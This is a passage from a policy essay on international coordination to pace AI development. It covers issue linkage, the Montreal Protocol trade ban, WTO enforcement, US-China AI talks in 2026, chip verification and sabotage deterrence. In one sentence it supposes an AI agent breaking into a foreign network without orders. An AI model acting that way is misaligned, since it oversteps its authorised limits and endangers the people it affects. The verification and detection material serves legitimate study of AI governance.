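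g(AI) + g(trade) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × [l(AI) + l(trade)].

Linkage can also make up for slow detection. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998) gives an example in which two firms can keep prices high in one market if their discount factor, which measures how much they value future profits, is at least 0.5. In a second market, where each round in effect lasts twice as long, they need at least 0.707. If they link the two markets, 0.618 is enough for both. Likewise, an AI agreement whose breaches take a long time to find could be easier to sustain if it were linked to a trade agreement whose breaches are obvious at the border.

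Tying together two identical issues adds nothing, because the link doubles both the punishment and the gain from cheating. With two copies of the AI agreement, a state that cheated on both would gain 8 and lose 6, so both would still fail. Two copies of the trade agreement would hold with or without a link. Bernheim and Whinston call this an "irrelevance result", as Thomas notes.

Linking two agreements can help even when they look equally difficult to sustain, if each country is tempted to break a different one. Suppose Country A faces the numbers in the table, while Country B faces the reverse, with a strong temptation on trade and a weak one on AI. If the agreements are separate, both fail, because A would break the AI agreement and B would break the trade agreement. If they are linked, each country would gain 5 and lose 7.5 by breaking them, so both hold. Limão describes an earlier model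 by Cesar and Zewe (1994) with a similar result.

### How a weak agreement can bring down a strong one

Linking a trade agreement to an AI agreement puts the trade agreement at risk. If the gain from cheating on AI rose from 4 to 7, a country could gain 8 by breaking both agreements and would lose only 7.5, so it would break a trade agreement it would otherwise have kept. This could easily happen in a race, since cheating may become much more tempting when a country thinks it is close to a decisive lead.

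False alarms are another danger. Thomas imagines two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a slump that looks to a firm like secret price-cutting by its rival. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation collapses in both only one time in 16. If a slump in either market ends cooperation in both, they lose both seven times in 16. Thomas finds that linking a market where firms can see everything to one where they can't may bring no benefit, and that with enough false alarms, firms do better keeping the markets separate.

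Tying a trade agreement to an AI agreement could easily make the trade agreement less stable. Suppose countries can judge trade violations reliably, but the monitor of the AI agreement wrongly reports cheating one year in ten. If every report ended both agreements, the trade agreement would have only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Such mistakes are plausible, since METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up varied widely with the method of analysis.

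The example also assumed that the threat of retaliation was more than enough to enforce the trade agreement. But countries can choose how far to cut tariffs, and they may already have cut them as far as that threat allows. In that case, Limão finds that linking unrelated issues strengthens the agreement that was harder to enforce and weakens the other. Countries would get more restraint on AI but higher tariffs. In an experiment by Phillips and Mason (1992), which Limão cites, people playing the role of firms likewise cooperated more in one market and less in the other.

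*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linking two issues adds strength when they are substitutes, meaning roughly that success on one makes up for failure on the other. Losing both then hurts more than the two separate losses added together. If the loss of both agreements in the table came to 6 a round instead of 5, the threat would be worth 9 instead of 7.5. If each agreement is worth less without the other, the threat shrinks. Limão finds that linkage can strengthen both agreements when the policies affect each other directly, as tariffs on cars and pollution taxes on carmakers do. But this happens only if damage such as pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and industries don't have too much influence over tariffs.

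In Limão's model, some governments refuse to link two issues even though doing so would raise total welfare. The link would weaken cooperation on one of the issues, and the people who would lose from that vote against it.

### How the Montreal Protocol attracted members

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. A country that stayed out would still benefit from everyone else's cuts. It might also gain business, because production could move there from countries that had joined, a problem economists call leakage.

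The treaty therefore banned trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products containing them. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, this ban was the main incentive for countries to join and comply. Negotiators had also planned to extend the ban to goods made using CFCs but not containing them. Experts decided that this was impracticable, so members never adopted it.

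Treaties with such rules often exempt non-members that meet the treaty's requirements, as SPREP's *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) explains. A country can then avoid the penalty by changing its conduct, even if it has political reasons not to join.

A ban on trade between members and non-members can make membership spread. Suppose there are 20 countries of equal size, and each would lose 6 by joining, after counting the gains from its own cuts. Without a ban, none joins. With a ban, each country also loses 1 for every partner it can no longer trade with. If 12 of the other 19 countries have joined, a country loses 12 by staying out and 13 by joining (6 plus 7 for the partners still outside), so it stays out. If 13 have joined, it loses 13 by staying out and 12 by joining, so it joins and the rest follow.

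The ban has turned a dilemma into a stag hunt, in which nobody wants to join first but a large enough group will attract everyone else. Wagner (2016) studies the timing of ratifications in similar terms. Ratifications speed up if each new member makes joining more attractive to the others, and slow down if it makes staying out more attractive.

Money can lower the tipping point. In the example, a fund that paid 4 of the 6 would lower it from 13 countries to 11. The Montreal Protocol's members set up such a fund in 1990, through which rich countries covered poorer countries' costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. Poorer countries also got easier limits at first, but they eventually had to meet the same limits as rich countries.

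The two incentives worked together in India's case. India had planned to make and use more CFCs, and at first it resisted joining the Montreal Protocol. By 1992 its potential export market was shrinking because members couldn't trade with it, and members were offering to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. India then signed, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Its decision doesn't show which incentive mattered more.

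### Did the trade ban make the difference?

Barrett says the threat of trade restrictions was enough, so members never had to impose them. He thinks other countries believed the threat because the restrictions would help members by stopping production from moving to non-members. A threat is harder to believe when carrying it out would hurt the country that made it.

But there is little evidence of how much an unused threat mattered, and the Montreal Protocol had other advantages. Ozone loss harms every country, partly by causing deaths from skin cancer, and replacing CFCs cost relatively little. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Countries may have joined simply because substitutes had become cheap.

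*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) challenges the idea that CFC substitutes were ready before the treaty. Dugoua compared patents on these substitutes with patents on molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. Patents on the substitutes rose substantially after governments signed the treaty. According to a summary of the research, the treaty and its later amendments triggered almost all the science and innovation on substitutes.

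Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty, and they made it easier for governments to agree on deeper cuts. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the limits on CFCs. Even without the ban, companies might have looked for substitutes as soon as their largest customers agreed to stop buying CFCs. I think the ban mainly influenced reluctant countries such as India, while the limits and the prospect of new sales mainly influenced the manufacturers.

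The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had no comparable trade ban. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were 30% above the level it had promised. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. Barrett points out that the country could negotiate a generous limit for that period or miss the target again, because nobody else enforced the penalty.

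Adding a trade ban to the Kyoto Protocol might not have saved it. Almost everything a country makes involves some emissions, so a penalty broad enough to matter would also hurt the countries imposing it. Barrett warns that harsher punishments are usually less credible. He also warns that countries would see a harsh penalty for breaking an unfair agreement as illegitimate and might retaliate. Members who fear penalties may also ask for weaker limits, the problem Downs and his co-authors saw in treaties with perfect compliance.

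### Judges who leave the punishment to others

The average tariff on industrial goods fell from about 40% to below 4% after countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947, according to *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (Maggi, 1999). The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over from GATT in 1995. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can ask for a panel of experts to judge the case. If the loser doesn't comply, the WTO can allow the winner to raise tariffs in return. It can't fine anyone or force a country to admit inspectors.

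The United States put tariffs on steel imports in 2002. The European Union complained, and won before a panel and on appeal, but the United States kept the tariffs. European officials then prepared retaliatory tariffs, to start in December 2003, on products including citrus fruit from Florida, a state President George W. Bush needed in the next year's election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. Barrett cites this as a threat that worked without being carried out. He adds that the long wait before retaliation probably made it worthwhile for the United States to break the rules.

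WTO members can also retaliate on a different issue. Limão notes that Ecuador, in a dispute over European restrictions on bananas, won permission to ignore its obligations to protect European intellectual property. For a small country, that may work better than a tariff, which would raise prices for its own people and barely affect Europe.

### Telling third countries

The EU could threaten the United States because the two traded so much. A weaker country may be unable to make such a threat, and Maggi argues that an institution like the WTO can help it by telling other countries about a breach.

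In an extreme version of Maggi's model, trade runs in a triangle: country A buys from B, B buys from C, and C buys from A. If A taxes B's goods, B can't retaliate, because it buys nothing from A. Suppose A gains 1 per round from the tax. C could tax A's exports, which would cost A 3 per round, but C isn't directly involved and may not know that A has broken the rules.

If the WTO informs C, and C retaliates from the next round on, A gains a total of 2.5 from restricting B's goods but loses 4.5, at the same discount factor of 0.6. A therefore does not restrict them. C has a reason to use its power over A because of what the WTO told it, though the WTO itself punishes nobody.

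If every pair of countries could hurt each other equally, informing third countries would add nothing. A country that expected everyone to punish it would cheat everyone at once, just as a country with two identical linked agreements would break both. Maggi also finds that third parties should threaten punishment only when a strong country cheats a weak one, and should threaten no more than necessary. Monitors make mistakes, so any extra punishment does needless harm. With many third countries, each has to threaten very little.

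Direct payments can't fully replace this arrangement. A weak country could pay a strong one to keep its tariffs low, but a payment large enough to achieve this would also tempt the weak country to stop paying.

The historical evidence for Maggi's theory is suggestive at best. When Maggi wrote, WTO members had never openly imposed joint sanctions on a country that broke the rules. The closest case was in 1951, when GATT members threatened severe action over American quotas on dairy imports, most of which came from the Netherlands. Maggi describes several disputes in which a strong country gave way to a weaker one, and thinks that fear of a wider reaction was one reason. This is hard to confirm, because other countries can punish a violator quietly, for example by being less helpful in the next negotiation.

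### Appeals to an empty bench

A government might also stop the institution from finding out what the government has done. Maggi expects this to make no difference if the institution can announce that it is being blocked, because other countries can punish the obstruction as they would a breach. This works only if governments obstruct solely to hide cheating, but Iraq had other reasons for obstructing.

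A more basic problem is that one member can stop the WTO from hearing appeals. Members appoint the judges of its Appellate Body, and a single member can block an appointment. According to Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, the first Trump administration blocked appointments until the body had too few judges to work, and the Biden administration didn't reverse this. The EU told other members in July 2026 that the WTO had not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal since December 11, 2019 (EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026)).

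A country that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits, and that it blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time on the day it appealed.

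By November 24, the United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body 102 times. At a meeting that day, 132 members proposed filling the vacancies. The United States answered that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a dispute panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods, and the United States objected.

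The United States kept up this obstruction for years, even though everyone could see it. Maggi's argument depends on other members punishing a country that blocks the institution, but they evidently weren't willing to punish the United States enough to stop it. Many of them may have valued access to the American market more than a working appeals court. The United States also had a stated legal grievance, so its partners couldn't be sure that it was only trying to escape the rules.

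The paralysis matters most for smaller countries, which would benefit most from a working institution. The EU can still threaten the United States with tariffs of its own, but a smaller country depends more on a ruling that others respect. Panels still hear cases and publish their findings, so third countries can learn about a breach even if the ruling never becomes binding.

Some members have got around the veto by signing an interim arrangement to send appeals to arbitrators instead. It covers only disputes between members that have joined. *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, a study of who joined and why, argues that governments weigh what they would gain or lose from stronger enforcement. This weakens any voluntary court, because the countries most likely to lose cases have the least reason to join.

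UBS Center's *The Multilateral Trading System* finds that most world trade still follows WTO rules, but that the system has become less able to contain conflicts. Countries that trade every day can watch and punish each other to some extent without a court. Rivals in an AI race may be unable to do the same, especially if the first serious breach could decide the race.

An AI inspectorate that needed every member's consent to appoint staff would be open to the same veto. Members could avoid this by letting a majority choose the inspectors, or by keeping the existing ones in office until replacements arrived. But the United States or China might then refuse to join, since each would be giving up its power to stop the institution if it lost trust in it.

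### A trade ban for AI

The closest AI equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban would be an agreement among countries to hold their own developers to a common pace and refuse to buy AI services from developers that went faster. Without the ban, the slower companies might lose customers to faster foreign ones, the same kind of loss that worried CFC producers. Members would therefore have their own reason to enforce the ban, which would make enforcement more credible to outsiders.

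Customers in member countries would bear much of the burden of the ban, because they would have to do without the fastest models. The ban would have to cover AI services themselves, because checking whether a foreign company had used a banned model to design a car or write a contract would be at least as hard as checking whether it had used CFCs to make a product. Members would also struggle to keep out a model that anyone could download.

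AI developers that slowed down would have no obvious equivalent to the substitutes that CFC makers could sell. A slower, better-tested model might attract some customers, but it wouldn't make up for losing the advantage of being first. The trade ban would also put little pressure on a government that wanted AI for military use and didn't need foreign customers.

Countries could threaten broader penalties, such as tariffs on all of a racing country's exports. Many countries could share the cost, as in Maggi's model. But they would have to agree on what counted as racing and who would decide, and a large country could retaliate against the smaller ones individually. The penalties might also be illegal. Limão notes that the European Commission has warned of problems if a country restricts trade for environmental reasons with a WTO member that never signed the relevant environmental treaty. Penalties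 under an AI treaty could raise the same objection.

### Cutting off the supply of chips

Chips are a more direct target, because a developer needs many of them to train a frontier model. In the example at the start of this section, a cheat on AI gained 4 and lost only 3, so the agreement needed a further penalty of 1. If a cheat also loses 1 in every later round from lack of access to chips, that loss is worth 1.5 today, which is enough for the agreement to hold.

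A stockpile can undo this. If the cheat has enough chips to avoid harm for one extra round, the same penalty is worth only 0.9 today, which is too little. Other suppliers can also undo it. If they replace half of the missing chips, the penalty falls to 0.5 a round, or 0.75 today. The main suppliers would therefore have to act together and quickly.

Chip suppliers would lose sales, while everyone would benefit from a slower race. Barrett describes a similar difficulty under the Kyoto Protocol, whose members could ban a violator from trading emission permits. Excluding a large buyer would lower the price of permits and hurt the countries that sold them, so those countries might refuse to take part. With chips, the lower price would also help the violator's rivals, who could buy the chips it was denied and train larger models unless the agreement limited them too.

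A fund could compensate suppliers for lost sales, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer members. Someone would have to set the money aside in advance, because suppliers might doubt a promise to pay them after a crisis had begun.

The penalty would also have to depend on conduct, unlike current US chip controls on China, because a country that will be denied chips whether or not it races has no reason to hold back. The countries threatening the penalty would have to say what would trigger it, who would confirm a breach and how the offender could get its supply back. Because monitors make mistakes, these countries might start by delaying a few shipments and stop all sales only if the evidence held up.

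Pressure could spread to countries that weren't racing. Janeba (2023), in *Extraterritorial trade sanctions*, models sanctions that also reach the target's trading partners, using the American sanctions on Iran after 2018 as the main example. In the model, such sanctions don't arise when everyone can verify the harmful activity. They can arise if the target also does something harmful that nobody can verify and the sanctioning countries differ in how much they gain from trading with it. Both conditions could apply to AI. Governments might be able to count chips but not see what researchers do with them, and a country that sells chips has more to lose from a ban than one that doesn't.

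Negotiating a limit can speed up a race. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found signs that countries made more CFCs before the treaty to raise the baseline for their cuts, and that this increased total world production. If governments announced that each country's limit on computing power would depend on how much it had when the talks ended, every country would have a reason to buy chips during the talks. Negotiators could avoid this by basing the limits on what each country had on a past date, if they had reliable records of it.

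## Who could stand between the United States and China

The most advanced AI developers are nearly all American or Chinese, so a worldwide agreement on the pace of AI development would need both governments. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to slow down. No outsider had an official role in these arrangements.

### What the two governments have agreed

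Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The AI commitments from the Washington meeting are the clearest, because both governments published them. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of the outcomes. The seventh item sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

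The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it calls AI "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November". Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

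On November 10 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 are harder to reconcile. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026),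 mentions neither agreement. It says Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Did both governments publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | Yes |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, without saying how it would work |
| Sharing test methods | Bessent expects it | Not in the September list | No |
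| Guardrails | Trump says some are needed | Xi calls for coordination on safety | No |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | Not in the report of the meeting | No |

The military agreement would be a large step if it were in writing. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their own statements. The agreement Bessent described covers every military decision made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

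The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, the US government could explain this before the Chinese government treated it as an attack. But each government decides what to report about itself, so neither can use the channel to check whether the other is racing.

Both countries have reason to want such a check. In September Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States. Each side suspected that calls to slow down were a trick by the other, and this kind of doubt stops the players in a stag hunt from cooperating.

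Nobody invited a third party to settle that doubt. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met Trump and Xi in China in November, but the results listed in Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) concern energy and nuclear risks.

### What the United Nations can offer

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists, which is to assess AI every year, and a Global Dialogue, where governments can discuss how to govern it. The panel can inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its members can read published research and question anyone willing to talk, but they can't enter a data centre or withhold anything from a country that races.

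They could still influence a race by changing what both governments believe about the danger. In the RAND model described at the start, a large enough shared risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A scientific assessment could bring about that change without penalising anybody, but only if both governments accepted it. If only one became more worried, it would still face a rival that wanted to race.

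The United States has made that difficult. At the UN in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Washington later voted against appointing the panel's members. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The Security Council, the UN body that can impose sanctions, cannot act against either country because both have a veto.

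China has been friendlier to international institutions than the United States has. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. It could offer poorer countries training and technology, but the United States is unlikely to trust inspections by an organization based in China.

### Two designs for a new agency

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify countries instead of companies. Its staff would check whether a government had adopted and was enforcing the agreed safety rules, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how governments supervise their airlines. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and would stop selling those countries chips and other materials for AI.

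Trager and colleagues chose this design partly because governments dislike letting foreigners into their companies. Under their plan, the regulator sees the company's secrets, and the agency mainly needs to see the regulator's work. The import ban would make membership more attractive as more countries joined, like the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol.

The design is weakest where the US-China race is most intense. It covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a project into its defence ministry. The agency would also rely on American and Chinese regulators to report on companies that their own governments want to succeed, whereas Gujarat's pollution regulator did not work for the factories it regulated.

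A draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, would give inspectors far more to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, well below what frontier models already need. Members would have to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

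The two limits go together because the number of chips determines how quickly a developer could reach the banned amount of computation. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned amount, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 would take three days, so inspectors would have to find it before the training started.

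Scher and colleagues accept such intrusive inspections because they think nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, so even the winner of the race would end up worse off. Their treaty would go well beyond pacing, and would also let members disable a secret project by force as a last resort. A government that thinks it can control what it builds will find the treaty much less attractive.

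### Scientists and hosts

Scientists from the two countries already talk to each other without needing their governments to agree. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers such as Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, they urged governments to fund research on verification, so that states could check each other's claims.

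These scientists can offer technical knowledge and a place to try out ideas that officials can't yet endorse. Few of them can see inside a frontier lab, and they have nothing to withhold. Their influence depends on reaching somebody in power, as Velikhov reached Gorbachev in 1986. In one respect their job is easier than the seismologists' was, because they can send their proposals to the official dialogue. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts met at the Brookings Institution in Washington in October 2026 to discuss practical ways to run the dialogue.

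Smaller countries have helped mostly as hosts. Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from both countries, who wrote the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They looked for safety research that competitors could share because all would benefit.

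A host can protect the privacy of a meeting and keep a process going when relations are bad, but it sees only what its guests choose to show it. After three summits in a year, Washington and Beijing have enough places to meet, so hosting alone would add little at the moment. A host with its own technical staff could do more, for example by running the incident channel and recording who reported what and when. Singapore or Switzerland would also want to keep a reputation for honesty in other disputes, and Kydd found that this motive can make a mediator credible.

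### Smaller countries as a bloc

Amadori, Alfour and colleagues argue in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) that smaller countries should act on their own initiative. They expect these countries to lose no matter who wins the race, because they would depend on the goodwill of any superpower that controlled superintelligence and would be in danger, like everyone else, if nobody controlled it. They propose a coalition that bans the development of superintelligence among its members and restricts trade with countries that continue developing it. The coalition would start with willing countries and put more pressure on the superpowers as it grew.

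The members wouldn't have to trust either superpower, and they could begin without permission. But many of them rely on the United States for defence or on China for trade, and either country could offer one member a good deal to leave. The threat would work best if it needed few members.

A few places have that kind of power because they control a step in making advanced chips.

| Place | What it supplies |
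|---|---|
| Netherlands | The only machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, made by ASML |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's most advanced processors, made by TSMC |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI processors need, made by SK Hynix and Samsung |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals and some of the equipment that applies them |

A single supplier that refuses to sell can stop chip production, at least until somebody builds a replacement, whereas in most coalitions a single country that refuses to join can weaken the penalty. The supplier countries can also see their companies' sales records, which would help an inspector estimate how many chips the United States and China should each have without relying on either side's word.

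The suppliers are poorly placed to use their power equally against the United States and China. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington influence over where it sells them, and ASML has never been able to ship its most advanced machines to China. Taiwan depends on American support against China, which claims the island as its territory. The suppliers can therefore join an American embargo on China much more easily than they can threaten the United States.

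The Dutch have already learned how quickly a superpower can respond. In September 2025 their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers began to run short, and in November the Dutch suspended the order that gave them control. A dispute over AI processors would be far more expensive than this one over cheap chips.

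### Can a device replace an inspector?

If the United States and China don't trust any country or agency to inspect them, they might still trust a measurement. *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter mentioned at the start, called for an international effort to develop the tools for such measurements. The global step in Amodei's plan also depends on these tools.

Some of the checks are simple. A trusted server can estimate a chip's location by sending it a request that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it, and so outside China. By December 2025 Nvidia had built software to verify the location of its chips, but installing it was optional for customers.

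It is harder to learn what the chips are doing without seeing the work itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

1. While a model trains, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if any part of the model did. The code doesn't reveal the model.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and the program.
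3. Inspectors pick some of the chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows that rerunning the recorded training produces the same fingerprints. If it trained something else, they won't match.

Random sampling keeps inspections manageable. If a developer has falsified 1% of its records, inspectors who rerun the work behind 300 randomly chosen records have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

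Real chips make this harder, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues tackled this problem for models that answer users' questions. They gave a trusted copy of the model the same question and the same random numbers, then compared its choice of words with the answer received. Within 300 tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether somebody had substituted a compressed version of the model. This kind of check could help show that the chips a developer says are serving customers really are.

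A complete verification system would need much more than this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through interviews or whistleblower protection. The layers overlap so that a state would have to defeat several of them to cheat. Most of the technology had not yet been built or tested against a determined opponent.

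Even with good devices, people would still have to agree on who designs them. China has already shown that it distrusts American designs. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one of the company's chips contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off. The two countries could reduce this distrust by designing a device together and letting each side take apart a random sample before installation. They would also need to agree on where to rerun the training, because whoever controls that computer can see the model.

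A device on a known chip also cannot find an unknown one. Finding hidden chips takes sales records, satellite images, informants and visits to suspicious buildings, with the same risks of spying that made inspections in Iraq so difficult. Verification technology can therefore reduce how much an outsider has to do and how many secrets it learns, but somebody still has to look for what the two sides have not declared.

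### Can anyone bind a great power?

Past cases support sceptics of this approach. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the court's authority and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China ignored the ruling. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little influence of their own.

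The superpowers' most successful arms treaties make the objection even harder to answer. Under the INF and START treaties, American and Soviet inspectors checked each other without an outsider. Washington and Beijing could do the same if they want to pace AI, and inspectors from a third country such as Singapore couldn't force them to if they were unwilling.

This argument is persuasive against any plan that relies on an agency to punish a superpower. It is less persuasive against an outsider that only supplies information, because in a stag hunt both sides may want to hold back but still race because they don't trust each other. The superpowers could count each other's missiles without learning how to build better ones, whereas an American who inspected a Chinese training run might learn the method. Rivals in AI therefore have a reason to use a third party, and the missile powers mostly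 lacked that reason.

Even if the objection holds, both governments must want the agreement, and that condition is hard to meet. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. No outsider could have made him want an agreement there.

### Restraint through threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the rivals can restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that if one state were about to gain control of superintelligence, its rival would regard this as a threat to its own survival and sabotage the project. The rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled the training, then move to open attacks and eventually bomb the data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and defend,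 so each side knows that a bid for dominance would probably fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the great powers.

Their argument has a great advantage over the proposals above because it doesn't require anyone to trust anyone else. It also answers the worry that a cheat might win before its rival could retaliate, since the rival retaliates before the race is over.

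In the payoffs used earlier, a lone racer gets 5, and two labs that hold back get 3 each. If successful sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of such sabotage is above 40%. To deter racing, a state whose spies find only half of its rival's secret projects must successfully sabotage more than 80% of the projects they find.

Mistakenly sabotaging rivals that are holding back weakens the threat, because a country that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to hold back. If a nervous state sabotages a third of these rivals as well as those that race, restraint is worth only 2 on average, and the chance of stopping a racer has to be above 60% to deter racing.

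*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that such mistakes are likely because nobody agrees on what a bid for superintelligence looks like from outside. Spies can count data centres, but a breakthrough in methods may leave no visible trace, so a state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Research spread across many sites, or copies of a finished model, would also be difficult to destroy, and a state that was bombed might retaliate.

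Hendrycks and his co-authors know that the threat of attack needs limits. They advise states to make clear which projects would provoke an attack, to build data centres away from cities, and to consider using AI systems as inspectors that could confirm compliance without revealing secrets. Their strategy supplies the punishment that a UN panel or a Swiss host lacks, but it still needs reliable information. A trusted outsider could help to provide it, and a report confirming that a state was holding back would protect that state from attack.

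### Chips as a lever

The United States can also slow China without a treaty or inspectors, by denying Chinese companies the chips they need. Chinese labs had got round earlier export controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump met Xi, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

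The controls appear to affect the companies they target. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. None of the proposed agencies has demonstrated a comparable effect on a lab's pace.

Supporters can also argue that the controls make American restraint safer. If China is further behind, American companies can spend longer on testing before they risk losing the lead. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and treats the two as parts of one plan.

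Slowing China's AI development with export controls would not end the race. American companies can use the extra time to test their models or to extend their lead, and the export rule doesn't require them to test. China can respond by making more of its own chips, which would gradually reduce American leverage. The controls would give the United States more influence over China's conduct if it offered to relax them in return for something it could verify, such as a limit on training that applied to both countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could test the improvement in relations.

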